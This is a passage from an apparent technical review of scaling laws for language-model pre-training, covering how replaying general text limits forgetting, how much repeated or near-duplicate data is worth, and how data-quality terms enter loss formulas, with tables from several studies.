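| 25% | 16 billion | 0.008 | 1.556 |
| 33.3% | 23 billion | 0.011 | 1.539 |
| 50% | 47 billion | 0.017 | 1.512 |
| 75% | 99 billion | 0.032 | 1.484 |
| 100% | never | 0.149 | 1.463 |

A developer with a budget of 20 billion tokens can use 25 percent finance text, because the peak comes in time, but not 33.3 percent. The CMR law interpolates between such points with another power law. For this model it is

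R = 0.225 × T^0.269 − 0.481,

which gives 29.8 percent at 20 billion tokens and 52 percent at 50 billion. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since it passes 100 percent at about 220 billion tokens.

The choice of mixture depends heavily on the requirement that the general loss has peaked and begun to fall. If the developer applied only the 0.05 tolerance, 75 percent finance text would also qualify. Compared with the 25 percent mixture, it lowers the finance loss by 0.072 and raises the general loss by 0.024. At 25 percent, the fitted general loss falls by less than 0.0001 between its peak and the end of the run, so the peak could easily occur elsewhere in a repeat run. The peaks for 33.3 percent and above are extrapolations beyond the end of the experiments.

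The critical ratio rose with model size, from 29.8 percent for the smallest model to 47.8 percent for the largest. Gu and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more room for new knowledge. But all four models had trained on the same 200 billion tokens, or 435 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 65 for the largest. The larger models were therefore less fully trained and may have had more left to gain from the replayed text. For the smallest model, the critical ratio was higher for scientific papers (36.7 percent) than for finance. Papers made up about 10 percent of its pre-training text, more than finance did.

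A ratio chosen for one budget may be wrong for another. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) makes this point about mixtures in general and says the best ratio can also change with model size and with reuse of domain text. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), however, reports that mixtures optimized on small runs work for much larger models, though that result is for pre-training from scratch with a fixed mixture and no repeated text.

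### Why the two laws disagree about general loss

At any fixed ratio, the D-CPT Law has loss falling throughout as D2 grows if B is positive and rising throughout if B is negative, so it cannot produce the rise and fall that Gu and colleagues observed. The two sets of experiments also differ in how much replay it took to stop the rise. Que and colleagues found that general loss fell with more tokens whenever general text made up more than 10 percent of the mixture. In Gu and colleagues' smallest model, general loss was still rising after 20 billion tokens with 50 percent general text.

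Part of the explanation is that the D-CPT Law starts too late to describe the initial rise. Que and colleagues used it to choose a mixture of chemistry and general text for training the 1.8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, while limiting the rise in general loss to 3 percent. The law gave a mixture with 92.4 percent chemistry and predicted a general loss of 2.9458 and a chemistry loss of 1.7284. The measured losses were close, at 2.9445 and 1.7291, but the general loss had started at 2.8602. If it was falling with D2 as the law requires, it must have jumped before the measurements the law describes.

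The chemistry mixture, with 7.6 percent general text, is also close to the limit of the law's validity. Que and colleagues found that when general text makes up 5 percent or less of the mixture, the general loss rises with D2 instead of falling. The turning point varied by domain but was always below 10 percent. They consider predictions below the turning point of little practical use, although that range includes the simplest form of continued pre-training, on domain text alone.

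The choice of general text probably matters more. Gu and colleagues replayed text from the distribution their models had already trained on for 200 billion tokens, so the models had little left to learn from it. Que and colleagues used Dolma in place of Qwen's own pre-training text. A model can get better at Dolma while forgetting other things, and the general loss reflects only the improvement.

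*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. The researchers continued pre-training Nemotron and Qwen3.5 models on German text for about 12 billion tokens. For replay, they used Nemotron's pre-training text with both model families, as a substitute for Qwen3.5's own in the second case.

| Model | German loss, no replay | German loss, 32% replay | Rise in general loss, no replay | Rise in general loss, 32% replay |
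|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.793 | 1.807 | 0.419 | 0.019 |
| Nemotron-30B | 1.812 | 1.818 | 0.437 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1.777 | 1.753 | 0.483 | 0.027 |

With the same replay share, general loss rose about five times as much in Nemotron-30B as in the similarly sized Qwen model. This comparison is only suggestive, because each result comes from a single run and the models differ in other ways. Thede and colleagues show mathematically that a model can lower its loss on substitute text partly by learning that text, without staying close to its original state. A falling loss on a replayed public corpus therefore doesn't prove that the model has kept its old abilities.

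### How much replay prevents forgetting

For small target corpora, very little replay may be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. The target sets held between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and replay made up 0 to 5 percent of the mixture. They read each result at the point where the loss on held-out target text was lowest. Their law for general loss is

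L = L0 + A × D2^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E,

where L0 is the general loss before continued training, p is the replay share and D2 counts distinct target tokens. Replay acts in this formula like extra parameters. For scientific papers B is 544, so 1 percent replay protects general loss as much as making the model 6.4 times larger.

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1 percent replay is enough to prevent most forgetting. With their fitted constants, that amount cuts the middle term by 96 percent for a corpus of mathematics problems, 75 percent for scientific papers and 51 percent for Wikipedia, where there was less forgetting to begin with. Replay does not remove the constant E, about 0.05, which they attribute largely to re-warming the learning rate.

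The 1 percent rule does not hold in ordinary continued pre-training. In Thede and colleagues' runs on legal text, the general loss of a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model still ended 0.125 above its starting point with 10 percent replay. This may be because forgetting grows with D2 under the law. With the exponent for scientific papers, 0.30, raising D2 from 30 million to 12 billion distinct tokens would make the middle term six times as large. However, this extrapolates far beyond the fitted range, and the legal runs also repeated some text.

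Replay also affects the choice of learning rate. When Marek and colleagues trained models on a mixture of old and new text, they could use a high learning rate, and so reach the target loss in fewer steps, without the extra forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes.

### When general text lowers the loss on the target

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can lower the domain loss, even though it takes up training steps that could have gone to domain text. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, of which 4 million came from the target domain. Some runs used only target text in the last stage of training. In others, the researchers mixed general web text into that stage and shortened the first stage to compensate.

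The benefit of replay was measured as data efficiency, which is how many times as much target text a run without replay would need to reach the same target loss. With the best replay share, data efficiency was 1.87 for instruction-following text, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. With one continuous learning-rate schedule for both stages, it was 2.06, 1.85 and 1.53, respectively. Replay stopped helping once 75 percent of the target text had been moved into the first stage.

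Kotha and Liang suggest two causes. Replay slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps after the switch, and it may keep the model from overfitting a small target set, which they repeated several times. Bethune and colleagues also saw small improvements in target loss from a little replay, mostly in small models, and they too attribute them to less overfitting. But the effect was so weak that they left the replay share out of their law for target loss.

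These results are compatible with the D-CPT Law, in which adding some general text can lower the domain loss when the amount of domain text is fixed, as it did in the music experiment. When the total number of tokens is fixed, the law predicts that the domain loss always falls as the domain share rises. Thede and colleagues' largest model contradicts this prediction, since replacing 32 percent of its German tokens with general text lowered the German loss from 1.777 to 1.753. The loss rose slightly for the two smaller models in the table. The runs without replay went through the German corpus about two and a half times, so the general text replaced repeated German text rather than new German text.

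Thede and colleagues also tested whether the share should stay fixed. Their method scores each candidate passage by how far the model's current loss on it exceeds a reference. For general text, the reference is the base model's loss, so the score measures forgetting. For domain text, the reference is the loss of a model already trained on that domain, so the score measures what remains to be learned. At each step, the model trains on the higher-scoring half of the candidates. The share of general text started near zero and reached 19 to 32 percent by the end of training.

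On legal text, this method matched the domain loss of a fixed 10 percent replay share, but general loss rose by only 0.071 instead of 0.125. In a separate comparison at the same average replay share, it also caused less forgetting than random selection. Two runs with the same token count and replay share can therefore end with different general losses, depending on which general text they use and when.

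## Repeated and redundant text

A developer with 1 billion tokens of legal text can reach D2 = 20 billion by training on it twenty times. The token count and mixture ratio are then the same as for 20 billion different tokens, but the model learns less because later passes partly repeat what earlier ones taught. Experiments have measured this effect only in models trained from scratch, so applying their results to continued pre-training requires further assumptions.

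### The value of another pass

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, many of them for repeated passes over subsets of the web corpus C4. They kept the Chinchilla law but replaced the token count with effective data. Suppose each pass is worth a fraction 1 − δ of the one before. Then r passes over U distinct tokens are worth U × (1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + …), with r terms in the sum. When δ is small, this is close to

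D_eff = U × (1 + r1 × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r1))), with r1 = (1 − δ)/δ.

For the first few passes, D_eff is nearly r × U. However many passes follow, it never exceeds U × (1 + r1).

Their fit gave r1 = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. The table uses this value and their C4 data exponent of 0.353.

| Passes | Effective data | Data term, compared with one pass | Data term if every token were fresh |
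|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 U | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 U | 63% | 61% |
| 20 | 11.9 U | 42% | 35% |

Twenty passes over the same text are about as useful as one pass over twelve times as much new text, and more passes can never raise that figure above 16.4. A direct comparison supports the estimate that four passes are only slightly less useful than the same amount of new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens.

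The value of r1 depends on how the models are trained. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* refitted the formula and got 7.8 on its own models, 14.0 with ten times the weight decay, and 23.8 on runs from Muennighoff's team. The choice among these values hardly matters for four passes, where they give 3.5 U to 3.8 U, but it matters for twenty, where they give 8.1 U to 14.1 U.

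The same reanalysis found a problem with the other constants in the law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from DeepMind's C4 runs. Those runs used different tokenization and preprocessing. With the borrowed constants, the law explained only 71 percent of the variation among single-pass runs, where nothing repeats, compared with 99 percent after refitting. With the refitted constants, a law that counts every repeated token as fresh explained 86 percent of the variation across all runs, up from 45 percent. Much of the apparent failure of the plain token count was therefore due to errors in the constants.

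### When repetition raises the loss

Effective data can level off but never shrink, so the formula cannot describe overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse on held-out text. Muennighoff and colleagues left most runs of this kind out of their fit. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* instead counts repeated tokens at full value and adds a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(r × U)^β + P × (r − 1) × N/U.

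The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per distinct token. This law adds one constant, P, and explained 95 percent of the variation among multi-pass runs, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data formula. Strong weight decay reduced P by about 70 percent.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, valued repeated tokens using measured single-pass runs rather than a fitted law. For each repeated run, they found how many fresh tokens would give a model of the same size the same loss. The gain over one pass, divided by the number of repeated tokens, is the average value of a repeat. Their main experiments covered five model sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, and up to 16 passes over web text.

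Tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of passes at which repeats are worth half a fresh token on average, and found that it follows

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24,

where D includes the repeats. The measured count was four to five for budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter and 10 to 12 at 300. It rises because more distinct text per parameter reduces the harm from repetition faster than it reduces the benefit of fresh text. Muennighoff's r1 implies a much higher count, about 25 passes at any budget. Training settings may explain part of the gap, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout.

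They also measured how much the loss increases when repeats replace fresh tokens. The increase was 0.020 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (r − 1) × N/U, the same combination as in the penalty above. Of 80 repeated runs with a suitable comparison, 21 ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. No effective-data formula can fit those runs, because it can't give a repeat a value below zero.

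The ratio of parameters to distinct tokens (N/U) also explains why studies disagree about how model size affects the best number of passes. With 1 billion distinct tokens, a 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and a 2-billion-parameter model after about four. When Chai and Xiong increased the distinct text in proportion to model size, the best number of passes on web text stayed near four.

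### Same counts, different losses

The order in which text is repeated also affects the result, even with the same number of passes and distinct tokens. Chai and Xiong trained models on 1 billion tokens in different orders. In one, the model went through the whole corpus before starting again, and in another, it trained on each block of text several times in a row before moving to the next. The second order raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while shuffling the blocks within each pass changed it by less than 0.01. Training on consecutive repeats also left almost no gap between training and held-out loss, which is usually a sign of little overfitting, even though the held-out loss was much worse.

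Concentrating repeats on less text raised loss by a smaller amount. Two runs used the same total number of tokens and the same number of distinct tokens. In the first, half the training tokens came from text the model saw twice, and in the second, a third came from text it saw four times. The second run's final loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher.

The kind of text has a larger effect on how many times it can be repeated. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources. After 16 passes, the loss on GitHub code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. Across the sources, text with more predictable token frequencies could be repeated fewer times before the loss rose. A developer who repeats a mixed corpus as a whole may therefore repeat the code too many times while further passes over the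 prose still help.

### Scarce text mixed with fresh general text

Developers often repeat only the scarce part of a mixture. Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple (2026) studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using over 2,000 training runs and models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce text was German, French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia or highly rated web pages. The rest of each mixture was general web text, which was plentiful enough that none of it was repeated.

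If a share h of D training tokens comes from U distinct target tokens, the model makes r = h × D/U passes over the target text. The best number of passes grew with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5 percent for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9 percent for the 539-million-parameter one. Both shares amount to roughly 20 passes at about 100 training tokens per parameter. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss.

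Sedova and colleagues conclude that mixtures tolerate far more repetition than single corpora, which developers often limit to four passes. The comparison is rough because the published repetition counts refer to different things.

| Passes | Source | What the count marks |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 | Muennighoff and colleagues | Repeats are still nearly as good as fresh text |
| 4 to 12 | Chai and Xiong | Repeats are worth half a fresh token on average |
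| 15 to 20 | Sedova and colleagues | Target loss is lowest for a fixed total of tokens, the rest being fresh general text |
| 59 | Muennighoff and colleagues | Loss is lowest for a 146-million-parameter model with 100 million distinct tokens and no limit on compute |

General text may well delay overfitting, but a fair test would apply the same criterion to both settings. Sedova and colleagues supplied about 60 billion German tokens, enough to avoid repetition, and found that a higher share of German text always gave a lower German loss, as the D-CPT Law predicts.

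Their law for a given model size is

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ × h,

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × U × (1 + r1 × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r1))).

General tokens count in full, while target tokens count τ times as much and lose value with repetition. The term γ × h adds a penalty for a larger target share. This is close to the kind of effective count that Que and colleagues did not test in their comparison, but it does not account for earlier training.

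The researchers fitted the law to the first half of training and used it to predict the second half. They gave more weight to runs with heavy repetition and a large share of target text, and compared the law with a version that counts repeated text as new.

| Target text | R², with repetition | R², repeats counted as fresh |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Wikipedia and scientific papers | 0.80 | 0.72 |
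| Highly rated web pages | 0.71 | 0.14 |

The difference is larger when the law is used to choose a mixture. The best share would typically have reached the same loss as the share chosen with the law using 26 percent fewer training tokens, or 88 percent fewer if the law had counted repeats as fresh. For a model larger than any used to fit the law, the reduction was 24 percent on mathematics but 58 percent on German.

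At a fixed share, D_eff always grows with D, so the law, like the formula it builds on, cannot predict that loss will rise as D grows. In many runs, however, the measured loss rose sharply.

### When a looser filter wins

A developer can also reduce repetition by accepting more documents. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages with a quality classifier and used different bands of the ranking as the scarce text for models with about 100 million parameters. The top 1 percent contained 26 million tokens, and the broader bands contained more.

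Up to about 5 billion training tokens, the best 5 percent of documents, excluding the top 1 percent, gave the lowest loss. After that, the best 10 percent, again without the top 1 percent, gave a lower loss. By 30 billion tokens, this broader band had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1 percent alone. When the researchers cut every set to the same size, the strictest filter gave the lowest loss throughout, so repetition caused the reversal.

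With five times as much text in each band, the crossover moved to about 14 billion tokens. With ten times as much, the stricter filter stayed ahead for all 30 billion. The best filter therefore depends on both training budget and corpus size. The test text was the data used to train the classifier, so "quality" here means resemblance to that text.

### Near-duplicates and data density

Counting passes detects only exact repetition. Two company filings that share most of their wording count as distinct text, even though a model learns little from the second. Ponnock suspected that such redundancy caused the shallow loss curve on financial filings. A corpus of near-duplicates can lose value within its first pass, in which case U is too high.

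Removing duplicates does not necessarily change how often the remaining text can be repeated. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens from either ordinary C4 or a heavily deduplicated version, and 59 passes were best for both. In a separate experiment, deduplication shrank a corpus from 178 billion tokens to 21 billion, and the model went through the smaller corpus four times, so exact repeats replaced near-duplicates. Deduplication did not improve the model's average score on language tasks.

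Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, tried to measure redundancy across a whole corpus. They trained over 400 models, from 20 million to 7 billion parameters, to study sub-scaling, their term for loss improving more slowly than a law fitted to earlier training predicts. They attribute sub-scaling to dense data and to poor allocation of compute between parameters and tokens.

Their density measure treats each text sample as a point in an n-dimensional space and groups the points into clusters. A cluster's density is its number of samples divided by the volume of a ball, whose radius is the samples' average distance from the cluster's centre. The method then calculates a radius for the whole corpus:

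R = average over clusters of (distance from cluster centre to corpus centre) / log(cluster density + 1).

The density of a corpus is its number of samples divided by the volume of a ball of radius R, and R is smaller when clusters are tightly packed. Density was 0.64 for the Pile, a large public corpus, 0.56 after deduplication, and 0.47 after the team selected samples to lower it.

These numbers do not convert into effective tokens. The volume of the ball grows as R^n, so in 100 dimensions a 1 percent smaller radius makes a corpus 2.7 times as dense. The measure also depends on the number of samples, so a larger sample of equally varied text can appear denser. Comparisons are meaningful only between samples of the same size, processed in the same way.

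### Redundancy or poor allocation?

Chen and colleagues' modified law for loss is

L = E + A × R_N/N^α + B × R_D/D^β.

The factor R_D equals 1 + 1/(1 + e^(−0.0081 × D/N)), where D/N is the ratio of tokens to parameters. R_N has the same form with a smaller constant, so both factors depend only on that ratio. R_D rises from 1.54 at 20 tokens per parameter to 1.98 at 500, which makes the data term fall more slowly. Density appears only in a separate law for task performance, as a multiplier that the team refits for each corpus.

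The modified law forecast loss later in training from the first quarter of a run with an average error of 0.34 percent across nine model sizes, compared with 0.71 percent for the Chinchilla law, and it was more accurate at eight of the nine sizes. In another comparison, the modified law's error at 500 billion tokens was 0.16 percent and the Chinchilla law's was 2.45 percent. The Chinchilla law tended to predict too low a loss. Learning-rate decay does not readily explain this, because decay late in a run should have pushed the measured loss below the forecast.

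The Chinchilla law already predicts that a small model gains little from a very long run, so poor allocation alone does not make the law wrong. Chen and colleagues open with Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters outperforming Llama-3 with 8 billion, despite the newer model's better data. With its published constants, the law also predicts this result. The predicted loss is about 0.03 lower for the larger model, even though it trained on 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 15 trillion.

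The experiments don't separate the causes of the extra slowdown that remains in long runs. The Pile holds about 800 gigabytes of text, roughly 200 billion tokens at four bytes each. If the 500-billion-token runs used it, they went through it more than twice, so exact repetition increased along with D/N. The team also trained models of 100 and 800 million parameters on dense and less dense text, and performance improved more slowly on the dense text. This supports redundancy as one cause, but the paper does not estimate how much of the slowdown it explains. Such an estimate would require forecast errors for corpora of different density at the same N and D, without repetition.

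### What would have to hold for a base model

The simplest way to apply these results to continued pre-training is to replace D2 with effective data in a law that includes a head start from earlier training. This assumes that repeated data loses value at the same rate for a trained model as for an untrained one. It also assumes that the base model has not already trained on any of the corpus. If it has, even the first pass is partly a repeat.

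It is harder to decide how to count distinct tokens per parameter for the overfitting penalty. For an 8-billion-parameter base model trained for four passes over a 1-billion-token corpus, z is 24 if U includes only the new corpus. Chai and Xiong's formula then predicts an excess loss of 0.61 bits per byte, nearly as much as Chinchilla's entire loss on general web pages. If U also includes 15 trillion tokens from the first stage, the predicted excess is practically zero. Experiments from scratch cannot show which count is more accurate. However, Bethune and colleagues found that held-out loss on small target corpora eventually rises in continued pre-training, so the first stage does not eliminate overfitting.

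The sub-scaling correction also depends on whether D includes the first stage. If it does, a model such as Llama-3-8B, with about 1,900 tokens per parameter, has already reached the maximum R_D of 2, and further tokens leave R_D unchanged.

Replayed text should also add less to effective data in continued pre-training than general text did in Sedova's mixtures, because a base model has already learned much of what such text can teach. For an untrained model, general text provides new information as well as breaking up the repeated text. Replay may still limit overfitting, as Kotha and Liang suggested when it lowered the loss on small, repeated target sets.

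The learning-rate schedule would also have to match. Sedova and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up, whereas many continued pre-training runs lower it towards the end. A lower rate makes the updates from later passes smaller, which could reduce both the benefit and the harm of those passes.

A developer with a large new corpus can measure how much less repeated tokens help than new ones. The developer starts two runs from the same base model with the same learning-rate schedule, one making a single pass through the whole corpus and the other making ten passes through a random tenth of it. Shorter runs on fresh text, each with its own complete schedule, can then be used to find how many new tokens are needed to match the loss of the repeated run.

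## Adding a data-quality term to the law

The effective-data formulas for repetition discount tokens that the model has already trained on. A quality term also discounts new text that is low-quality, so a billion tokens of garbled web pages can count for less than a billion tokens of well-edited prose.

### What a quality factor can explain

Suppose each token in a corpus is worth q tokens of some reference corpus. Then D tokens have the effect of q × D, and the data term becomes

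B/(q × D)^β = B × q^(−β) × D^(−β).

A constant q multiplies the data term by the same factor at every D. On logarithmic axes, this shifts the data term's curve without changing its slope. The shift is modest because β is small. With β = 0.28, halving q raises the data term by only 21 percent, and even tokens worth a tenth of the reference don't quite double it. The small β also makes q hard to measure from losses, since a 2 percent error in the data term becomes a 7 percent error in q.

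Runs on a single corpus cannot determine q, because they determine only the product B × q^(−β). Estimating q requires at least two corpora, tested on the same text, and the assumption that they share B, β and E. If one corpus then needs twice as many tokens as the other to reach the same loss, its q is half as large.

A constant q does not change the loss floor, so two corpora that differ only in q approach the same loss, and the better one has lower loss at every data size. If their curves cross, the corpora must also differ in something other than q.

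The slope changes only when q depends on D. This happens if a developer uses the best text first and adds worse text as the corpus grows. If the average worth of a token falls as D^(−s), effective data grows as D^(1−s), and the data term falls with an exponent of β(1 − s). With s = 0.25, an exponent of 0.28 becomes 0.21. The model learns as much from each effective token as before, but a fit to the raw token count shows slower learning.

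### Adding known amounts of noise

The surest way to know a corpus's quality is to damage it deliberately. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added noise at seven levels to translation data and to web text from C4, and trained models on three amounts of each. They proposed

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ).

Q is 1 for clean text and falls towards 0 as quality drops. Its simplest definition is one minus the share of corrupted tokens. The law is the case where q is constant, with q = Q^(γ/β). Subramanyam and colleagues report that effective data falls proportionally less than Q does, and that the law also predicted losses that were not used to fit it.

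Their theoretical argument implies a steeper fall. They consider a classifier whose yes-or-no training labels have been flipped at random with probability η, which makes D examples worth D × (1 − 2η)² clean ones. With Q = 1 − η, the factor is (2Q − 1)², which they approximate by Q². The approximation is poor because the factor falls as Q⁴ near Q = 1. With 10 percent of labels flipped, the factor is 0.64, while Q² is 0.81. The gentler fall in the experiments suggests that corrupted tokens harm language models less than wrong labels harm this kind of classifier.

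A second definition sets Q = e^(−Δ), where Δ is a dataset's "deficiency", and requires that merging independent datasets adds their deficiencies. Merging two datasets with Q = 0.9 each then gives Q = 0.81, although the average token is no worse than before. Deficiency would have to be an average per token for the law to make sense as a corpus grows.

Injecting noise makes an experiment easier to control, but real corpora seldom differ in this way. Medical papers and patient forums differ in subject, style and reliability, and a corruption rate measures little of that.

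### Computing quality from the text

Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, used two measures that a developer can compute before training. Diversity is the size of the text after compression with the program gzip, divided by its original size, so repetitive text scores low. Syntheticity is the inverse of the text's perplexity under a fixed teacher model, Llama-2-7B chat. The effective token count is

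D_q = D × exp(c1 × diversity + c2 × syntheticity).

The team at Meta trained models of 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters on random web text, on web text selected to resemble the test questions, and on paraphrases written by a language model. They put D_q into a Chinchilla-type formula and used the formula to predict average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks instead of loss. Fitting it to 210 data points gave c1 = −12.8 and c2 = 0.64.

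Because c1 is negative, more compressible text counts as better. One token of text that compresses to 35 percent of its size counts as much as 1.9 tokens of text that compresses to 40 percent. Syntheticity matters much less, since lowering the teacher's perplexity from 10 to 5 raises the effective token count by only 7 percent. The formula cannot hold far outside the fitted range, because a single page copied endlessly compresses to almost nothing and would count as excellent data. Subramanyam and colleagues try to fit the same two measures into their own framework, but they treat higher syntheticity as lower quality, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found.

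Repetition also complicates the result. Every run processed roughly 95 billion tokens, but the datasets held 2 to 10 billion, so the models made about 48 passes through the smallest and 9.5 through the largest. D in this law therefore counts distinct tokens at a fixed training length, and its exponent partly measures the harm from repetition.

Predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.83, but the team measured this on the same runs they used for fitting. The correlation also covers all model sizes, and larger models tend to be more accurate whatever their data, so it does not show how much the quality term contributes.

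### Ranking text and counting passes

A law from ByteDance combines quality with repetition and has the strongest held-out test of the four proposals. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, scored web pages with two quality classifiers and divided them into six buckets, from the top 5 percent to the bottom 20 percent, which they did not use. They treat training as the accumulation of information:

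info = sum over buckets of f_d × U_d × log D × (1 − e^(−λ × r_d / log D)).

Here U_d is the number of distinct tokens from bucket d, r_d is the number of passes over them, and f_d is the bucket's quality density. Each pass adds a fixed fraction, e^(−λ/log D), of what the previous one added. The constant λ is larger for larger models, so repeats lose value faster in them. The loss follows L = 3.74 × info^(−0.044). L is an average perplexity that the team derived from accuracy on five benchmarks, so it is not directly comparable with loss on held-out text.

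They fitted the law to 27 runs, with nine model sizes from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and three mixtures. The mixtures took 80, 48 or 24 percent of their tokens from the top bucket, so the runs passed over it about 16, 10 or 5 times. The team assumed that density falls exponentially from bucket to bucket and obtained f_d = e^(−0.922d), where d is the bucket number, counted from 0.

| Bucket, by quality rank | Worth of a token on first exposure | Average worth if the corpus includes everything down to this bucket |
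|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 5–20% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 20–40% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 40–60% | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 60–80% | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The last column, calculated from the fitted densities, shows how declining quality can lower the apparent exponent. A developer who moves from the top 5 percent to the top 80 percent has 16 times the tokens but only about three times the effective data. Over that range s averages 0.58, so a data exponent of 0.28 would look like 0.12. These figures depend on the assumed exponential shape, which also rules out the possibility that a lower bucket is more useful than a higher one.

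Liu and colleagues tested the law on two new preset mixtures, on 25 random mixtures and on models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on 425 billion tokens. The average error was 0.15 percent of L and the largest was 0.96 percent. Because the exponent is small, these errors correspond to about 3.5 and 24 percent of the information. A conventional power law in compute, fitted to the same small models, underestimated the losses of the large ones. The conventional law also ignored repetition, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from accounting for quality.

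Choosing a mixture is harder than predicting the loss, because good mixtures give similar results. For the 25 random mixtures, all on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.76, which leaves about 40 percent of the variation unexplained. The law still helped in one test, a search over 100,000 simulated mixtures for a 2.5-billion-parameter model. The selected mixture took half its tokens from the top bucket and nearly all the rest from the next one, and it did better than the presets. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens to draw from, the recommended share of top-bucket text falls from 55 percent at 300 billion training tokens to 40 percent at a trillion. This agrees with Sedova's finding that a looser filter works better in long runs.

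The law explained the results less completely for models trained far longer relative to their size. Their results fell on a separate line, nearly parallel to the first, so the same amount of information corresponded to a different loss than it did for the other models.

### Pricing derived tokens against fresh ones

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, skip the measurement of text and set the price of a token by its effect on loss. They distinguish U fresh tokens from D′ derived ones, which are either repeats or paraphrases of the fresh text:

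L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + η × D′)^β.

The price η is 1 if a derived token is as good as a fresh one and 0 if it is useless. It falls as the ratio x = D′/U grows:

η = (R/x) × (1 − e^(−x/R)).

For repetition, this is Muennighoff's formula, where R caps the total value of the extra tokens, in multiples of U. Muennighoff's cap was a constant 15.4, but Qin and colleagues let it vary with model size and fresh tokens per parameter, with R = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ. In leave-one-run-out cross-validation, a constant cap gave about 40 percent more error than this variable one.

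They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on text from the Dolma-3 corpus, with up to 120 billion derived tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases. The next table applies their fitted constants at 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Ceiling for repeats | Ceiling for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

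Paraphrasing text works better than repeating it for very small models, but repeating works better for larger ones. For the 600-million-parameter model, each token repeated over three extra passes is worth 0.70 fresh tokens, while each token in the same amount of paraphrased text is worth only 0.24. The value of a repeated or paraphrased token therefore depends on the text, the model and the budget. The value of a paraphrased token may also depend on the model that wrote it, since that model's ability limits what it can add.

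The researchers tested the law by fitting it to the models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicting the losses of those with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8 percent of the loss, compared with 5 percent on the fitted runs. They describe this as a clean transfer, but under the published Chinchilla constants, an eightfold increase in data lowers the loss of a one-billion-parameter model by only about 6 percent, which is less than the error. The law may well capture the broad pattern across these runs, whose losses varied unusually widely because some had just 30 million fresh tokens, but it is too imprecise to decide between two similar corpora.

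Errors in the rest of the formula also affect the value of η. When the researchers calculated η for individual runs, it sometimes exceeded 1, which they attribute to misfit in the single-pass law.

### Does quality change the exponent?

All four laws keep β fixed and use quality to adjust the token count. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, the largest study of text treatments. They made 23 corpora from the same web crawl by filtering, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the pages. They then trained over 2,000 models, each on a single pass through its data, and tested them all on the same outside texts. When they fitted the Chinchilla formula to each corpus separately, both the coefficients and the exponents differed. The table shows four stages of one filtering sequence.

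| Corpus | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial perplexity filter only | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Badly formatted pages also removed | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Exact duplicates also removed | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

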